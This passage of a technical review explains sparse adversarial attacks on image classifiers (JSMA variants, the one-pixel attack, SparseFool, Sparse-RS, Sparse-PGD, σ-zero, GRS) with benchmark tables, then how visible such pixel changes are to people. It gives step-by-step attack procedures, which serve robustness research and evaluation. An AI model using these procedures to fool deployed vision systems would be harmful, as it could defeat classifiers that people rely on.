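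Carlini and Wagner undid the defence by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradients. Their modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It worked just as well when it chose one pixel at a time, as expected from the algebra above. Carlini and Wagner say the attack fails with unmodified logits, but Wiyatno and Xu report that it succeeds 100% of the time when brightening pixels.

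### Dropping the target and the direction

JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target label and whether to brighten or darken pixels before the attack starts. Wiyatno and Xu removed these choices in two steps. Their non-targeted version lowers the true class's score instead of raising a target's, and stops when the model predicts any wrong label. In each round, their Maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class and in both directions, then makes the highest-scoring change. It also records past changes so that it doesn't brighten a pixel in one round and darken it in the next.

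They compared the versions on three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. These are the average numbers of changed values, using probabilities:

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, brightening, easiest target | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Non-targeted, brightening | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal JSMA | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Maximal JSMA changes the fewest pixels on MNIST and slightly more than plain JSMA on the other two datasets. The comparison puts Maximal JSMA at a disadvantage, however, because it needs only one run, whereas an attacker has to run plain JSMA against all nine wrong labels to find the easiest.

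Wiyatno and Xu also tried smaller steps, changing each pixel by 0.1 at a time and by no more than 0.5 in total. On MNIST, Maximal JSMA then changed 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, but the L2 norm of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

### Weighting the score

The problem of hopeless classes has a neater solution than switching to probabilities altogether. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, keep the logits but multiply each competing class's rate by that class's current probability. They call the result Weighted JSMA, or WJSMA. If F is the list of probabilities, B becomes

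B = Σ Fⱼ · ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all j ≠ t

The weights come from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability, which contains exactly this sum.

Suppose the network gives one class a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, a third class 0.01, and the remaining seven classes 0. A pixel lowers the leading class's logit at a rate of 2 and raises each of the seven zero-probability classes' logits at a rate of 0.5. In plain JSMA, B is −2 + 7 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the pixel fails. In WJSMA, B is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the pixel passes if it also raises the target.

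Taylor JSMA, or TJSMA, corrects for pixels that are already bright. It multiplies every rate by 1 − xᵢ, the distance the pixel can still move. Since this factor enters both A and B, a single pixel's score is multiplied by (1 − xᵢ)², which is 0.01 for a pixel at 0.9 and 0.64 for one at 0.2.

Combey and colleagues tested the three attacks on the test images that their networks classified correctly, with a budget of 112 changed values:

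| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| WJSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| TJSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

JSMA's 87.3% is ten points below the original 97%, although the network design and the budget are much the same. The researchers attribute the gap to their network being better trained. On a second, less accurate network, JSMA reached 96.7%, and the other two attacks exceeded 99.5%. The original result therefore partly reflects the particular 2015 network that was attacked.

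The new attacks are also somewhat faster than JSMA. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with WJSMA and 2,797 with TJSMA. The new attacks are faster because they need fewer rounds, while each round takes nearly the same time. When Combey and colleagues processed the images in one large batch, all three attacks took about 250 seconds.

They then built non-targeted and maximal versions and ran them on 1,000 photographs of traffic signs, in 43 classes:

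| Attack | Success | Values changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted WJSMA | 95.3% | 17.6 | 760 |
| Non-targeted TJSMA | 96.9% | 15.9 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
| Maximal WJSMA | 99.4% | 15.5 | 6,302 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.8% | 13.6 | 260,751 |

Non-targeted TJSMA was more than five times as fast as non-targeted JSMA. The number of rounds can't explain the whole difference, because JSMA would have needed only about one and a half times as many even if every failed attack had used its whole budget. Some of the difference probably comes from the code, since the researchers had to write their own version of the older attack.

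To test the attacks in a black-box setting, Combey and colleagues trained a substitute for a traffic-sign classifier that returned only a label. Non-targeted TJSMA, using probabilities and changing 1% of the values, fooled the substitute on 80.1% of images and the real classifier on 50.3%. When it changed 5% of the values, it fooled the substitute on 100% of images and the real classifier on 77.2%.

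They also compared non-targeted TJSMA, without a budget, to FGSM. On CIFAR-10 the two perturbations had almost the same L2 norm, 2.93 for TJSMA and 2.74 for FGSM with a cap of 0.05. TJSMA fooled the network every time and FGSM 88.2% of the time. FGSM's perturbation was eleven times as large as TJSMA's under the L1 norm.

The best-known claim for WJSMA and TJSMA is that they run more than 50 times faster than the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on CIFAR-10, based on a test with 100 images. The Carlini-Wagner attack took about an hour and a half to produce nine targeted examples from one image, while the new attacks took 100 seconds. Most of that advantage comes from JSMA itself, since the new scores made it only 1.3 to 1.4 times faster on MNIST. The ratio also depends heavily on the code and settings. Carlini and Wagner reported that their L0 attack was only 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised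 JSMA. The Carlini-Wagner attack also changed fewer values, an average of 25 compared with about 37 for TJSMA. Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks, like JSMA, still require too much computation for datasets of large images.

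## How few pixels are enough, and how fast can they be found?

Researchers have found several ways to pick fewer pixels than JSMA does and to pick them faster. JSMA was too slow to run on ImageNet, but Croce and colleagues fooled standard ImageNet classifiers by changing only 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.1%. Networks trained specifically against sparse attacks still resist them fairly well.

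These attacks let a chosen pixel take any value an image can hold, so the changes stay perceptible even when there are few of them, as Zhong and Liu remark. (Other sparse attacks also limit how visible each change is.)

### Why the L0 norm is hard to minimise

Finding the smallest number of changes that fools a network is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 50,176, even before choosing their colours.

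Gradients don't help minimise the number of changed values, which is what the L0 norm counts. A change of 0.3 adds 1 to the norm, and so does a change of 0.4, so the norm's gradient is zero for every value that has changed. Where a value starts to change, the norm jumps from 0 to 1 and has no gradient. But the L2 norm falls smoothly as a change shrinks, so an optimiser can use its gradient to reduce it.

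A fixed pixel budget also makes the search harder because the set of allowed perturbations is non-convex. With a limit of 50 pixels, for example, two allowed perturbations can change entirely different pixels, and the halfway point between them then changes 100. PGD can still take a gradient step and then move to the nearest allowed perturbation, but under an L0 budget that means keeping the k largest changes and erasing the rest. The final move can therefore differ a lot from the gradient step. PGD₀, an attack by Croce and Hein, works this way, and Zhong and Liu report that it is very likely to get stuck in a local maximum.

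### Pruning a dense perturbation

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with many changed pixels and narrows them to a minimal set by running their L2 attack repeatedly, as *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) summarises it. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much the pixel contributes, then restores the least useful pixel and leaves it out of the next run. The attack stops when the remaining pixels are no longer enough to fool the model.

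The four-pixel image from before has a margin of 0.5 and gradient entries of 4, −2, 2 and −1. The L2 attack changes the pixels by +0.08, −0.04, +0.04 and −0.02, which contribute 0.32, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02 to the fall in the margin. The fourth pixel contributes least, so it is dropped first. The next run changes the other three slightly more to compensate. After two more rounds, only the first pixel is left, with a change of +0.125. The L2 norm has risen from 0.1 to 0.125, while the L0 norm has dropped from 4 to 1.

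On a real network, each round may take thousands of forward and backward passes, which is why the attack took about three days on Combey and colleagues' 1,000 traffic signs. The attack also never brings back a pixel it has removed, so it can miss a smaller set.

### Searching for a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of changed pixels to one and stopped using gradients. Each candidate attack is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. According to Akhtar and Mian, the search starts with 400 random candidates. It uses differential evolution, which combines the numbers of existing candidates to make new ones and keeps a new candidate if it does better than the one it would replace. The attacker needs to see only the network's class probabilities.

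Changing one pixel was enough to make the networks mislabel 68.36% of the test images in a Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 and 16.04% of the ImageNet test images. The networks gave the wrong label an average probability of 73% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on ImageNet.

Success rates were lower than 68% on the original CIFAR-10 test set: 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% on three networks, as *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports. One pixel is also a larger share of a CIFAR-10 picture than of an ImageNet one. It makes up 0.1% of the 1,024 pixels, the same share as 50 pixels on ImageNet.

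### Treating the boundary as flat

*SparseFool* (2018) introduced an attack of the same name that uses DeepFool to find a nearby point where the label changes and treats the boundary there as flat. The attack then moves the image towards that flat boundary one value at a time, starting with the value that has the steepest gradient and going on to the next when the first reaches its limit. If the real boundary is further away, the attack repeats the process from the new image.

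SparseFool takes much less computation than scoring pairs of pixels or evolving candidates. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that on MNIST, SparseFool's perturbations were 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's and took 4.7 times less time to compute. SparseFool was also more than 1,000 times faster than the one-pixel attack on MNIST, though the one-pixel attack found sparser perturbations on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, SparseFool changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels, or about 105 of 50,176, in seven seconds per image. Changing the same number of randomly chosen values fooled the networks far less often.

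SparseFool doesn't limit its changes to a fixed budget, and Zhong and Liu found that its performance drops sharply when they trim its perturbations to fit one. It also does badly on networks with adversarial training. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, its median perturbation changed at least 3,070 of an image's 3,072 colour values on three of four such CIFAR-10 networks.

### Swapping pixels at random

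Sparse-RS ignores gradients and searches by trial and error:

1. Pick k pixels at random, and give each one of the eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each at 0 or 1).
2. Swap some of these pixels for others, and give the new ones random extreme colours.
3. Run the network. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

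The attack always changes as many pixels as it is allowed, because Croce and colleagues expected larger perturbations to succeed sooner. With 150 pixels (0.3% of the image), it fooled a standard VGG network on every ImageNet photograph that the network had classified correctly. It needed 171 queries on average but a median of only 25, so a few difficult images account for most of the queries.

Surprisingly, this blind search beat attacks with access to the network's gradients. With 50 pixels, Sparse-RS raised VGG's error to 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for PGD₀ and 42.6% for a version of JSMA adapted to large images. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD's weakness under an L0 limit to the discrete structure of the set of allowed perturbations, which doesn't suit continuous optimisation.

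### Optimising a mask

Zhong and Liu went back to gradients but separated the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. Their Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as

δ = p · m

where the mask m is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 everywhere else, and p holds the change that each pixel gets if it is chosen. The attack updates p with the same sign steps as PGD, limited only by the valid range of pixel values. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the attack gives every pixel a continuous score, moves the scores along the gradient, and sets the mask to 1 for the k highest. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the attack still hasn't succeeded, it draws new random scores.

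The projected version of the attack updates the colours of only the pixels currently in the mask. The unprojected version updates every pixel's colour, so a pixel that enters the mask later is less likely to have a useless colour. Neither version is better on every network, so Zhong and Liu run both, followed by Sparse-RS, in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack gets 10,000 steps and works only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

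The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that three networks still classify correctly when the attacker may change 20 pixels, or 2% of the image. The times are for 1,000 images on the last network.

| Attack | Standard network | Trained against L-infinity attacks | Trained against sparse attacks | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 87.4% | 89.8% | – |
| SparseFool | 17.5% | 52.6% | 88.3% | 92 |
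| PGD₀ | 0.4% | 25.2% | 86.1% | 750 |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0% | 6.1% | 61.8% | 59 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 0.0% | 9.0% | 84.6% | 42 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 0.0% | 15.6% | 81.7% | 45 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 0.0% | 5.3% | 61.7% | 148 |

On the standard network, 20 pixels are more than enough, and the newer attacks work almost equally well. On the last network, however, testing with Sparse-PGD alone would overestimate accuracy under attack by at least 20 percentage points. Zhong and Liu attribute this to gradient masking, where the network's gradients stop pointing towards changes that would fool it.

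Zhong and Liu trained that last network, sTRADES, on images attacked with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD, using a loss that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images. They also trained a network called sAT with ordinary adversarial training, and it kept 36.2% accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack. Sparse-RS can't replace Sparse-PGD in training because it is weak with only 20 steps.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that cutting the training attack to a single step reduced the accuracy of sAT under sparse-AutoAttack to zero and that of sTRADES to 31.0%. One network trained this way learned to handle only its one-step attack, classifying 90.4% of the images from that attack correctly but only 77.5% of the clean ones. Weakening the one-step perturbations didn't produce successful attacks either, so the researchers concluded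 that the main problem is the single step's poor choice of pixels, not the size of the changes.

### Replacing the count with a smooth curve

Cinà and colleagues' σ-zero is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation instead of working within a budget. It replaces the L0 norm with a sum that does have a useful gradient:

L0 ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a value that changes by 1 adds 0.999 to the sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged value adds 0. The sum therefore roughly counts the large changes and mostly ignores the tiny ones. Its gradient pushes small changes back towards zero and leaves large ones nearly alone. The push is about 10,000 times as strong on a change of 0.02 as on a change of 1.

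The attack minimises

loss + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where d is the number of colour values in the image. While the network still gives the right label, the loss is the margin plus 1, and once the label is wrong, the loss is zero. The search therefore lowers the margin until the label changes, then reduces the number of changes until the original label returns, and carries on alternating in this way. It has no constant like Carlini and Wagner's c, which an attacker has to search for separately for each image.

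The smooth sum isn't enough on its own. When Cinà and colleagues removed the other parts of the attack, it changed every value in the image by a small amount. So σ-zero also applies a threshold, which it adjusts as it goes:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective, and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step against the gradient, and clip the image to the valid range. The first step has a size of 1, and later steps shrink.
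3. Set every change smaller than the threshold to exactly zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. If the image now fools the network, raise the threshold by 0.01 times the step size. Otherwise lower it by the same amount.
5. If this is the sparsest successful perturbation so far, save it.

After 1,000 rounds, the attack returns the saved perturbation. With no limit on the number of changes, the attack fooled every network in the table below on 100% of the images. The table counts changed colour values.

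| Network | Median values changed | Share of all values | Wrong label within 50 values | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | | | | |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5 | 0.003% | 95.9% | 1.18 |
| **Adversarially trained** | | | | |
| ImageNet, least resistant | 3 | 0.002% | 87.4% | 2.75 |
| ImageNet, most resistant | 23 | 0.015% | 65.1% | 5.72 |
| CIFAR-10, against L-infinity | 11 | 0.36% | 95.4% | 0.73 |
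| CIFAR-10, against L2 | 15 | 0.49% | 97.6% | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, against L1 (first) | 32 | 1.04% | 73.0% | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, against L1 (second) | 20 | 0.65% | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Fooling an adversarially trained ImageNet network takes a median of three changed values, against five for the standard network. This seems odd, since adversarial training is meant to make networks harder to fool. It is probably partly because an image the network already gets wrong counts as a success with zero changes, and adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. At 50 changed values, the standard network is easier to fool, as expected.

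The closest competitor was BBadv, an attack by Brendel, Bethge and others that starts from an image the network already gets wrong and works back towards the original. Its medians on the three ImageNet networks in the table were 7, 4 and 31, but it took 178 to 232 seconds per image. σ-zero found sparser perturbations and was at least 30 times as fast. FMN, a gradient attack designed for several norms, was a little faster than σ-zero, but its medians were higher, at 12, 9 and 58.

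Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, running each gradient attack for 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS for 2,000 queries. σ-zero outperformed them all in 17 of 18 settings. Against the most resistant ImageNet network, with a budget of 100 colour values, it succeeded on 78.8% of the images, compared with 66.3% for projected Sparse-PGD and 45.9% for Sparse-RS.

### When to trust a gradient

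Sparse-RS does not use the gradient, while Sparse-PGD follows it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures which of the gradient's predictions remain accurate when a pixel changes completely, and uses the results to build a new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS).

A gradient is accurate only for small changes. Suppose you change a colour pixel by v, a list of three changes between −1 and 1. The gradient predicts some fall in the margin, and the paper proves a limit on how wrong that prediction can be:

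|actual change − predicted change| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ 3λ/2

Here λ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel changes. The error limit grows with the square of the change, while the predicted effect grows in proportion to it. Reducing the change in each colour from the full 1 to 0.007, the cap in the panda example, divides the predicted effect by about 143 and the error limit by about 20,000. So a gradient can predict the effect of FGSM's tiny steps accurately but the effect of turning a pixel from black to white poorly.

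The researchers didn't try to compute λ. They tested the predictions directly by running a search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks and pausing it before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, they tried every possible addition of one pixel and every possible removal of one, and compared the true effect with the predicted one. These are the results before step 1,000:

| Prediction tested | Standard, ImageNet | Adversarially trained, ImageNet | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | sTRADES, CIFAR-10 |
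|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding a pixel (correlation) | −0.21 | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.10 to 0.28 | −0.13 |
| Ranking of pixels to add (rank correlation) | −0.17 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.11 to 0.28 | −0.17 |
| Ranking of pixels to remove (rank correlation) | 0.43 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.07 to 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Picks the best of eight extreme colours | 21% | 15% to 23% | 26% to 36% | 11% |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean useless ones. For the colours, pure chance gives 12.5%.

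On ImageNet, predictions of the effect of adding a pixel were almost useless, and the pixels that looked most promising were often the worst. On one adversarially trained network, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of candidates would lower the margin by 0.079 on average, but they raised it by 0.053. Predictions about which pixel to remove were much better on ImageNet, perhaps because the search can use the current contribution of a pixel already in place. On sTRADES the rankings were backwards, which explains why Sparse-PGD does so badly there.

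### Letting the gradient suggest and the network decide

GRS keeps the random swaps of Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to decide which ones to try:

1. Start with k random pixels in random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Give each unchanged pixel a score for how much the gradient predicts it would lower the margin. Give each changed pixel a score for how much it seems to contribute now.
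3. Draw some pixels to add, favouring high scores, and equally many to remove, favouring low scores.
4. Set each new pixel's red, green and blue values to 0 or 1, according to the sign of the gradient.
5. Run the network on the new image. Accept the swap only if the true loss improves.
6. Don't propose the same pixels again until a swap has succeeded.

Near the boundary, the loss in step 5 is the margin. The number of pixels per swap starts at 80% of the budget and shrinks over the run.

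A setting called the temperature, which is 4 for additions and 1 for removals, controls how strongly the draw favours pixels with good scores. At a temperature of 4, a pixel that scores two standard deviations better than the average is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel. At 1, it is about 7.4 times as likely. The search follows the ranking for removals more closely because that ranking is often more reliable. When the researchers lowered the temperature for additions to 1 as well, the share of images on which the attack failed rose from 7.4% to 13.0% for one ImageNet network and from 7.8% to 11.0% for another.

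The gradient stays the same until the search accepts a swap, so without the rule about repeated proposals, the attack would keep returning to the same few high-scoring pixels.

Step 5 matters most. Sparse-PGD accepts every move, so misleading gradients can lead it away from a good set of pixels. The paper illustrates this with a simplified model of a 1,024-pixel image, in which the attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten of the 50 helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every move succeeds about once in 70 million steps at best, while a search that tries random swaps and keeps only the improvements succeeds in about 300 steps.

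Real networks show the same effect on a smaller scale. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, its failure rate rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. The other choices had smaller effects. In an earlier version of the attack, replacing the colours chosen using the gradient with random extreme colours lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and picking the pixels uniformly at random lowered it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

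### GRS against the ensemble

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures compute in units of 10,000 forward passes, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. A 10,000-step run takes one unit for Sparse-RS and three for GRS. Sparse-AutoAttack takes up to seven, including three for each of its two Sparse-PGD runs.

The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classifies correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better result from that attack's two versions.

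| Network | Pixels changed | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5 (0.5%) | 6.8% | 8.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 (1.0%) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20 (0.04%) | 20.0% | 23.9% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 (0.1%) | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100 (0.2%) | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
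| **Adversarially trained** | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, nine networks | 20 (2.0%) | 5.8–18.2% | 5.8–15.4% | 4.7–13.7% | 3.1–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 (2.0%) | 35.2% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 (2.0%) | 61.4% | 80.5% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 (0.1%) | 9.5% | 10.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 (0.1%) | 40.3% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| **Cost in units** | | 1 | 3 per version | up to 7 | 3 |

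(XCiT is a transformer, a different kind of network from the ResNets.)

The main comparison covers 18 settings: 13 on CIFAR-10, and the five ImageNet networks with 50 pixels each. In 17, GRS beat the ensemble or came within one percentage point of it. GRS was significantly stronger in eight of these, and there was no statistically significant difference in the other nine. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks, where GRS left 6.4% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 4.7%.

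GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the ensemble's three attacks took 527 to 699 seconds. That makes GRS 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast, but this somewhat overstates its advantage. All three attacks were run on every image for the timing, whereas sparse-AutoAttack normally skips an image once one attack has succeeded on it. The official code for Sparse-RS is also slow and accounts for roughly half of the ensemble's time.

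σ-zero looks much weaker here than in Cinà and colleagues' own tests. With 20 pixels, it left 19% to 37% of the images unbroken on the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The counting rule is probably part of the reason. σ-zero tries to change as few colour values as possible, so it gains nothing from changing all three colours of a pixel, while the other attacks can do so at no extra cost. It also doesn't aim for a particular budget. On three of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with 50 pixels, it came much closer, leaving 5.5% to 8.1% where GRS left 4.0% to 7.7%.

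GRS needs gradients, so an attacker who sees only a network's outputs still has to use something like Sparse-RS. The researchers chose three of GRS's settings by comparing nine variants on two ImageNet networks, but they used separate images for the final test and found similar gains on other networks. It is unclear why GRS works on sTRADES. The gradient's predictions there are at or below chance, yet GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points, and removing the parts that use the gradient weakens it.

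Even the strongest of these attacks fails on some images that another one breaks. On sTRADES, GRS leaves 58.0% of the images correctly classified and the ensemble leaves 61.3%, but only 56.3% survive both. The share of images that no choice of 20 pixels could break may be even lower.

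## Why do people see the changes?

An attack limited to 20 pixels usually has to change each of them a lot, and people easily spot a small dot that differs sharply from its surroundings. An attack that spreads over the whole image can keep every change tiny. The network's gradients determine how large the changes have to be, but whether people see them also depends on the rest of the picture, the screen and the viewing distance.

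### Fewer changes have to be larger

Treat the network as linear near the original image, and let gᵢ be the rate at which the margin changes as value i changes. An attacker who may change k values, each by at most c, does best to pick the k values with the largest gradients, ignoring sign, and move each one by c in the harmful direction. The margin then falls by c times the sum of those k gradients. To remove a margin of m, the attacker therefore needs

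c ≥ m / (sum of the k largest |gᵢ|)

Adding another value to the set can only enlarge the sum, so changing more values never requires a larger change to each.

Take an MNIST-sized image with 784 values, a margin of 1, and a gradient of 0.05 at every value:

| Values changed | Change needed at each | In steps of an 8-bit file | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.026 | 6.5 | 20 | 0.7 |
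| 100 | 0.2 | 51 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 0.625 | 159 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 255 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 19 | 1.05 (impossible) | – | – | – |

With 20 values, the attacker has to move each one across the full range, so every chosen pixel must start completely black or white. With 19, no attack can succeed. The L1 norm is the same in every successful row because, with equal gradients, the effect depends only on the total change.

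Real gradients are unequal, which helps a sparse attack. Suppose 32 of the values have a gradient of 0.35 and the other 752 share the rest, so that the gradients still add up to 39.2. Changing all 784 values still takes 0.026 each, but changing only those 32 takes 0.09 each instead of 0.625. Three of them are enough if each changes by 0.95. An attack that changes fewer values therefore still has to change each one by much more.

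### The trade-off on real networks

In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how freely attacks can replace large changes with small ones. They gave three attacks a fixed L1 budget, then capped the change to any single colour value. A version of Auto-PGD fooled a standard ImageNet network on 89.0% of images without the cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

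To rule out the possibility that the capped attack made smaller perturbations overall, the researchers reran the uncapped attack on each image with the same total change as the capped attack. The median across images of the largest change to any value was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, or about 117 steps against 4. They also calculated an effective number of changed values, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, which equals k when k values change by the same amount. It rose from 215 without the cap to 1,770 with it.

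Trimming a finished perturbation works less well than limiting the changes from the start. On a CIFAR-10 network, an attack that capped changes at 16/255 throughout succeeded on 92.2% of images. Running it without the cap and then trimming the larger changes to fit lowered the success rate to 46.7%, because trimming removes part of the total change without adding any elsewhere.

The tests behind GRS showed that the linear formula is unreliable for changes as large as a saturated pixel. In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) found that the true class's score changed roughly linearly under small perturbations, but that the effect levelled off as the perturbation grew. They attribute this to the network's rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. A stronger perturbation leaves more of these units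 at zero, where they no longer respond to further changes. A sparse attack may therefore need more pixels than the formula predicts.

The useful changes also tend to lie on the object. When Luo and colleagues kept only the part of a perturbation that covered the object, accuracy fell about as much as with the whole perturbation. Keeping only the background part left accuracy about 40 percentage points higher. Someone trying to name the object is likely to be looking at the part of the picture where changes lower accuracy most.

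### Contrast, fineness and distance

Vision scientists often measure visibility with striped patterns called gratings. A grating's contrast is the strength of its light and dark stripes relative to the background. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the viewer's field of view, so finer stripes have a higher frequency. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the minimum contrast a person needs to detect the grating. *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart* describes the plot of contrast sensitivity against spatial frequency as roughly an upside-down U. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width and need more contrast to see very broad or very fine ones.

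Contrast sensitivity also depends on conditions other than spatial frequency. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combined measurements from 18 studies into one model that also accounts for flicker, brightness, the colours of the background and the pattern, the pattern's size, and its distance from the point where the person is looking.

A dense perturbation can consist largely of very fine detail, so zooming in can reveal noise that was invisible at normal size. If neighbouring pixels become alternately lighter and darker on a screen that shows 60 pixels per degree, the pattern has 30 cycles per degree. Enlarging the image so that each image pixel fills a four-by-four block of screen pixels lowers this to 7.5 cycles per degree, which is much easier to see. Moving closer to the screen also lowers the number of cycles per degree.

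*Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) measured how fine a high-contrast pattern can get before people stop seeing it, by moving a display on rails towards and away from 18 observers. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree for black-white patterns, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. The paper notes that a 2024 iPad Pro has 65 pixels per degree at a distance of 35 centimetres. At that distance, the average observer could see single-pixel detail in black and white or in red and green, but not in yellow and violet. The black-white detail would disappear at about 51 centimetres. Faint noise would disappear at a shorter distance, because these limits are for strong contrast.

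The limits are also lower away from the centre of gaze. Ten degrees to the side, the black-white limit was 2.3 times lower and both colour limits were nearly five times lower. A viewer may therefore miss fine coloured noise until they look straight at it.

### Why a single bright pixel stands out

A bright pixel can stay visible from a distance at which people can't tell neighbouring pixels apart. To see a striped pattern, the viewer has to separate the light stripes from the dark ones, but a speck only has to be bright enough. People can see a star for the same reason, although it is far too small for them to make out its shape.

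The eye's optics blur any tiny spot to a minimum size, and the visual system adds up the light that falls within a small area. Ricco's law states that for spots smaller than that area, the brightness needed for detection is inversely proportional to the spot's area. Halving a pixel's width cuts its area to a quarter, so it needs four times the extra brightness to be just visible. Enlarging the image makes a speck easier to see for the same reason, though the gain shrinks once the speck is larger than the summing area.

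Tuten, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial summation in the human fovea*, measured the area over which vision sums light at the centre of gaze. They tested four observers with spots of light between 0.43 and 9.25 sixtieths of a degree across. The area covered several light-sensitive cells. Correcting the eye's blur and cancelling its small movements made almost no difference to the area's size, so they conclude that the nervous system does much of the summing.

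This summing favours dense noise over sparse specks. Imagine that the area covers a square of nine image pixels. In the 784-value example, the dense attack changes each pixel by 0.026, and if the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel and leave a typical total of 0.08. One pixel from the 32-value attack contributes 0.625, about eight times as much. (The comparison is rough, since a screen's light output isn't proportional to the pixel value.)

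A speck is also easy to see because it contains all spatial frequencies equally, so some of its contrast always falls in the middle range, where people are most sensitive. Alternating noise has nearly all its contrast at the finest scale, where people are less sensitive.

### Differences between neighbours

The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the digits that JSMA had altered, because an isolated white pixel on black differs by 1 from each of its four neighbours and so adds 4 to the sum.

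The attacks in the table above add very different amounts on a flat grey image, assuming for the sparse attack that the changed pixels don't touch and have room to move:

| Perturbation | Added to the sum of squared differences |
|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.026, up or down at random | about 2 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.026, in a chequerboard | 3.9 |
| 32 separate pixels by 0.625 | 50 |

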